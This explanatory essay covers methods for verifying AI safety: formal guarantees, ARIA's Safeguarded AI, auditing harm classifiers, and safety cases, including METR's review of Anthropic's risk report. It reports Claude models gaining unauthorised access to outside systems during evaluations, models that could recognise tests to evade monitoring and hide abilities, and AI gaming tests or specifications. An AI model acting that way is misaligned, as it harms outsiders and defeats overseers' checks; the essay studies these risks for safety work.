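Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous Predictors, and that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors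 would be 10^−20,000.

This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, without which the figure means very little. If one Predictor in a million has a misconception about depression that causes all 10,000 errors at once, the dangerous share is at least one in a million. Similarly, sharing a power supply makes two brakes more likely to fail together. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding too many dangerous Predictors, but tests alone can't confirm it.

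The theorem also measures danger against an ideal reasoner with the same data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. It doesn't cover misuse or agents built around the Predictor either. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

Little can be measured yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting software must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. LawZero has published an experiment, but it tested existing language models. Llama, Olmo and Qwen models could detect and locate disturbances to their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model might use such disturbances to tell that it is being trained. That is a reason for concern about ordinary models, but it isn't evidence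 that a Scientist AI works.

LawZero does have money to build one. In September 2026 it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

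The largest change of plan has been in Britain, at Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, a lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for requiring powerful AI to operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

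In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

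ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs that come with proofs, beginning with cybersecurity. One possible demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. The programme invited teams to apply by 1 July 2026, either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. It is due to end in late 2027.

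This is a retreat from guaranteeing what a powerful AI will do to guaranteeing particular things it makes. It is also a sensible choice, because the rules of a programming language define what a program does, so most of the world model already exists, and a property such as "nobody can log in without the right password" is fairly easy to state. ARIA hasn't abandoned physical systems, but somebody first has to build and check a model of the electricity grid or drug supply chain in question. As part of that work, one team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains.

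### Objections to formal guarantees

Critics doubt that anyone can adequately model the harms that matter most. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and give no strong guarantee about the physical world, and that the most concerning AI threats are too complex to model. Nobody has a model of the human body that can predict the effect of any new molecule, or a model of society that can predict the effect of a persuasive message.

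Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They reply that a model can represent what its builders don't know, so that the guarantee gets weaker as the uncertainty grows. This avoids overstating safety, but may leave the guarantee too weak to justify any useful action. For example, if the model allows that a person might respond to any message with any harmful act, no message can be shown to be safe.

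Their second reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to consider every plan. People used poisons effectively for centuries, for example, without knowing how cells work. Even if a powerful AI contains a good enough model, its developers would have to extract and check it before relying on it.

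A stronger reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. A classifier's developer also assumes that the labels account for the effects a molecule or message will have, but that assumption is much harder to find and challenge. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model when the two methods are equally accurate, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough.

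Defining harm may be as hard as predicting it. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people, and remark that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower properties. A developer may be unable to define what a pedestrian looks like, but can still require that the car hit nothing. DNA synthesisers could come with a proof that they can't make listed pathogens, though the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. AI systems could also help people compare two definitions by finding cases where the definitions give different answers, but someone would still have to decide which answer was right, as with the flooded road.

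The most general objection is that a proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from computer security, where attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In one kind of attack, a program repeatedly reads one row of memory cells until the electrical disturbance changes values in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to access. The proof about the software can still be correct, but it doesn't cover this attack because, in its model, memory changes only when a program writes to it.

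They recommend checking the model's predictions while the system runs, as the drone's safety filter did, and switching to a trusted backup when the predictions fail. A developer can also limit how long the system runs before somebody must verify it again. Both measures help only with mistakes that become visible before they cause harm.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialist work. AI systems can now do much more of that work. A developer doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small program can check each step. Dalrymple and colleagues say people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. Requiring a proof also makes cheating harder than ordinary tests do. An AI rewarded for passing tests can write code that handles only the tested inputs, but a proof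 has to cover every possible input.

This could remove some practical obstacles to derivation. Engineers could prove a system safe again after every update, or use a more detailed model than would be practical to analyse by hand. AI can also search for the safety certificates that control engineers find hardest to produce, such as a control barrier function for a robot run by a neural network. Ammann notes that checking such a certificate can take far less work than finding it.

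But when proofs are easier to produce, it is also easier to prove the wrong thing. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of patients by urgency, and specifies only that the output must be in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI can prove it. To rule this out, the developer also has to specify that every patient on the original list appears in the output exactly once. A person writing the program would be unlikely to return an empty list, because they know what the list is for. An AI that searches for anything provable may well do so. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

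Faster proofs don't supply missing measurements. An AI could quickly produce a thousand correct proofs about a car's stopping distance, but someone still has to measure how hard the car can brake on a wet track.

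## What can an outside auditor check?

An auditor who doubts a car's braking figure can ask for the test report or repeat the test on a wet track. A classifier is harder to check because it contains no single number that the auditor could measure again.

With direct learning, an auditor can check the labelling policy, labelled examples, threshold and test results. The auditor can read the policy, relabel a sample of the examples, recompute the threshold from the held-out cases and run new tests. Tests show only which side of the classifier's learned boundary between safe and unsafe particular cases fall on. Nobody can read the boundary itself, because it depends on millions or billions of weights that mean nothing individually.

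When a safety rule is derived from a model of the world, an auditor can dispute its assumptions, specification and chain of inference separately. For example, they could accept the stopping formula and reject the braking figure, or accept both and object that "no contact" ignores injuries from hard braking. Much of this advantage disappears if the world model is a neural network. In Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter, an auditor could inspect the failure labels and the reachability equation, but the model that connects them turns each scene into 544 numbers with no stated meanings.

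### Tracing a missed hazard

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road hits a stationary obstacle. The log shows that the safety check started full braking 25 metres from the obstacle and that the car hit it at 14 m/s. The auditor has to find out why the check didn't start braking sooner.

If the check used the stopping formula, the auditor can recompute the required gap as 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres and confirm that the software followed the formula. The auditor can also use the log to calculate the actual braking rate, which was (20² − 14²)/(2 × 25), or about 4 m/s², rather than the 8 m/s² the formula assumed. The auditor traces the assumed rate to a test on a dry track, then recomputes the gap with 4 m/s² and confirms that the corrected check would have triggered braking at 50 metres.

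If the check was a classifier, the log shows only that its score crossed the threshold at 25 metres. The auditor can look at the score at 35 metres. If it was close to the threshold, a stricter threshold might have prevented the crash, but if it was well on the safe side, the fault probably lies in what the classifier learned. A search of the training data then finds thousands of approaches, none on a wet road. This is a strong lead, but to test it the developer has to add wet-road examples, retrain the classifier and replay the crash. Even if the retrained classifier triggers the brakes in time, some doubt remains, because the added examples may have made it more cautious at long gaps on every road.

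A latent safety filter lets the auditor test each part separately. If the failure detector recognises the images of the crash, the fault is probably not in the labels. The auditor can then give the world model the images from just before the braking and the braking command. If the model predicts that the car will stop in time, the error is in the encoder or the transition model. Comparing the latents of two images that differ only in whether the road is wet can help the auditor tell which. If the latents are the same, the encoder has discarded the wetness, much as the finished world model in Mootz and colleagues' maze discarded the block. These tests can locate the faulty part, but the auditor can't read the reason for the fault from the part's internals.

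The example favors derivation because the error was in a number that somebody had written down. If the car had instead driven into floodwater, which its specification didn't cover, every step of the derivation could have been correct, and the auditor would have had to notice the omission.

A check can also miss a hazard if nobody runs it on the relevant cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and in four incidents Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An argument that the attacks couldn't harm outsiders because the simulation was sealed would have been valid but based on a false premise.

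Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered that set, which contained the fourth incident, only while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as serious.

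Anthropic has disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who examined only verdicts could miss a gap like this, so whatever the method, auditors also need a record of which cases each check processed.

### A classifier with 28 readable weights

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to make a chatbot's harm classifier easier to dispute. The system assumes that the chatbot will comply with a request, then lists who might be affected, what might harm or benefit them, and what the effects would be. It grades each effect by likelihood and extent, and marks it as immediate or delayed. Two small language models write these lists, one for harms and one for benefits. They learned from 18.5 million entries that larger models had generated for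 about 19,000 prompts.

A separate formula turns the lists into a score:

harmfulness = sum over all effects of γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

Each W is a weight, benefits count as negative, and γ reduces the influence of benefits and delayed effects. The formula has 28 adjustable numbers, including one for each of 16 categories of harmful action. The researchers fitted these numbers to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

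Across six sets of test prompts, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2 out of 100. WildGuard, the best of the ordinary classifiers, scored 71.7, and GPT-4 scored 81.6. SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, which supplied 55 per cent of the prompts and so dominates the average. SafetyAnalyst scored 75.4 on it and WildGuard 58.2, but WildGuard did better on four of the other five sets. If every set counted equally, WildGuard would average 87.0 and SafetyAnalyst 86.6. The harmless prompts were all in two sets that made up a tenth of the total, so needless refusals barely affect the average.

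The readable formula therefore seems to lose little accuracy, though the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. But it is slower. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard on the same hardware.

An auditor can see what the system treats as important. Defamation has the highest weight of any harmful action, above harm to children. A benefit counts 7.6 per cent as much as a harm, so it takes about 13 benefits to offset one otherwise similar harm. Unlikely effects count for almost nothing, which is questionable for a request about dangerous pathogens, where a small chance of an enormous harm may be the main reason to refuse. An ordinary classifier might have learned the same priorities without anyone noticing, but here an auditor can change a weight and recompute every verdict.

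Writing the formula down also makes a weakness easy to spot. The formula adds up effects separately for each affected group, so a model that divides the same public into ten groups instead of five could double the score.

### Does the explanation drive the verdict?

A model can write a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern.

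An auditor can check how SafetyAnalyst gets from its list of effects to a verdict, because a formula computes the verdict from that list alone. If the auditor deletes an effect, the score changes by a known amount. But the language models that write the lists are as opaque as any other classifier. They could react to an alarming word and then list harms to match. Li and colleagues had 126 people review the lists, and most found them plausible, but a list written to justify a verdict may also seem plausible. A better test would be to change one fact in the request, such as whether a medicine is for an adult or a child, and check whether only the relevant effects change.

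Later guardrails that write out predicted consequences differ in how directly their verdicts depend on those predictions. In SafePred, the predicted rule violations determine the risk score. Vanguard's label doesn't have to follow from its forecast, although better forecasts did improve its decisions. An auditor can't tell from a good safety score alone whether forecasts influenced the decisions, since Zhao and colleagues' agents sometimes scored higher with corrupted forecasts.

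### What a label records

The 28 weights depend on 500 labels, so an auditor may want to know what those labels record. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images. Participants judged how harmful they found each image, how harmful others would find it, and whether it fitted categories such as violence or bias. They also wrote 5,372 optional comments.

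Many of the comments contained reasons that the categories left out. Some people objected to distorted faces, or to red paint that looked like blood. Participants mentioned fear more than any other emotion, often about violent images but also about images rated as harmless. They consistently thought that images would harm others more than themselves, though the size of this gap varied between demographic groups. The written guidelines affected which images people flagged and how they justified it. The comments overrepresent the participants who wrote the most, because a third wrote none and 14 per cent wrote more than 20 each.

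A label depends partly on who answered, what they were asked and which instructions they had. This matters most for borderline cases. If 40 per cent of people consider an image unsafe, a panel of five has a 32 per cent chance of labelling it unsafe by majority vote, and two such panels would give it different labels 43 per cent of the time. If a classifier's output differs from one panel's label, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the other panel's label would have matched its output. A stored label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show how divided the raters were, so the auditor should ask for the individual ratings and the instructions.

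Derivation can show what these disagreements are about, though it doesn't remove them. Two people who would label a request differently may agree on its likely effects but disagree about how much those effects matter. An ordinary classifier's training data combines both judgments in one label, whereas SafetyAnalyst lists the effects and uses separate weights for their importance.

### Safety cases

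Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this car will not hit stationary obstacles on the roads where it may drive". The developer divides this into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

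Every kind of evidence leaves something else to establish:

| Evidence | What it supports | What the case must also establish |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's test results | It misses few unsafe cases of the kind tested | New cases resemble the tested ones, and the labels are right |
| An unsafe set computed from equations | The car can avoid harm if the model is right | Braking and sensor errors stay within the assumed limits, and the specification covers the harms that matter |
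| A learned world model's past predictions | It predicts well under the recorded conditions | It still predicts well for new actions and conditions |
| A machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the premises | The premises are true |

An auditor also has to consider how the claims combine. If the main claim depends on five smaller ones, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 per cent.

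A world model that predicts well may still provide little of what a safety case needs. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a discussion published by the University of York, Zou (2026) points out that such models usually come without an explicit statement of their assumptions, the limits of their uncertainty or what counts as acceptable behaviour. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case needs to establish how worsening visibility causally affects the safety of a particular car.

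Suppose the recordings come from careful drivers who slow down in fog and have no more collisions than usual. A model that predicts collisions from visibility alone would be accurate for those drivers but badly wrong about a car that keeps its speed. The problem is smaller for a robot's own movements, because recordings of random actions show what each action causes. But nobody can vary the weather at random, so the auditor needs some other reason to trust the model's predictions about fog.

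Zou also notes that a vehicle's perception system, planner, simulator and safety case may each use a different definition of acceptable risk. An auditor who checked them separately could approve all four and miss the conflict. To address this, York proposes a model that represents causes and assumptions explicitly. The discussion includes arguments for such a model but no tests of it, and describes better prediction as a necessary foundation for it.

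### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) defends eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. Another is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and a third is that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it had gone unnoticed.

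The last claim means that one mistake need not lead to disaster, but the claims can fail together. A model with strong hidden abilities might both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitoring. Anthropic's list of the section's four main limitations includes stronger hidden abilities and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

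Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from models available in July was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk whatever its aims are, but this reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is serious because a clean test result is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably have produced it too. For example, an auditor might start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is misaligned. If an aligned model would pass the tests 95 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 80 per cent, a pass lowers that suspicion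 only to 8.6 per cent. A misaligned model might pass that often if it could recognise a test and behave well during it. METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Breaking the argument into claims lets a reviewer accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the reasons for it, which a single overall safety score would not have allowed. METR (2026) drew a similar distinction in May when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

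Auditors with more access can check more, but their readers may not be able to check the same evidence. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. With the same access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

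Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the quality of the investigators' work. Such investigations still need a company's cooperation, but Illinois will require some outside scrutiny. The state's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026).
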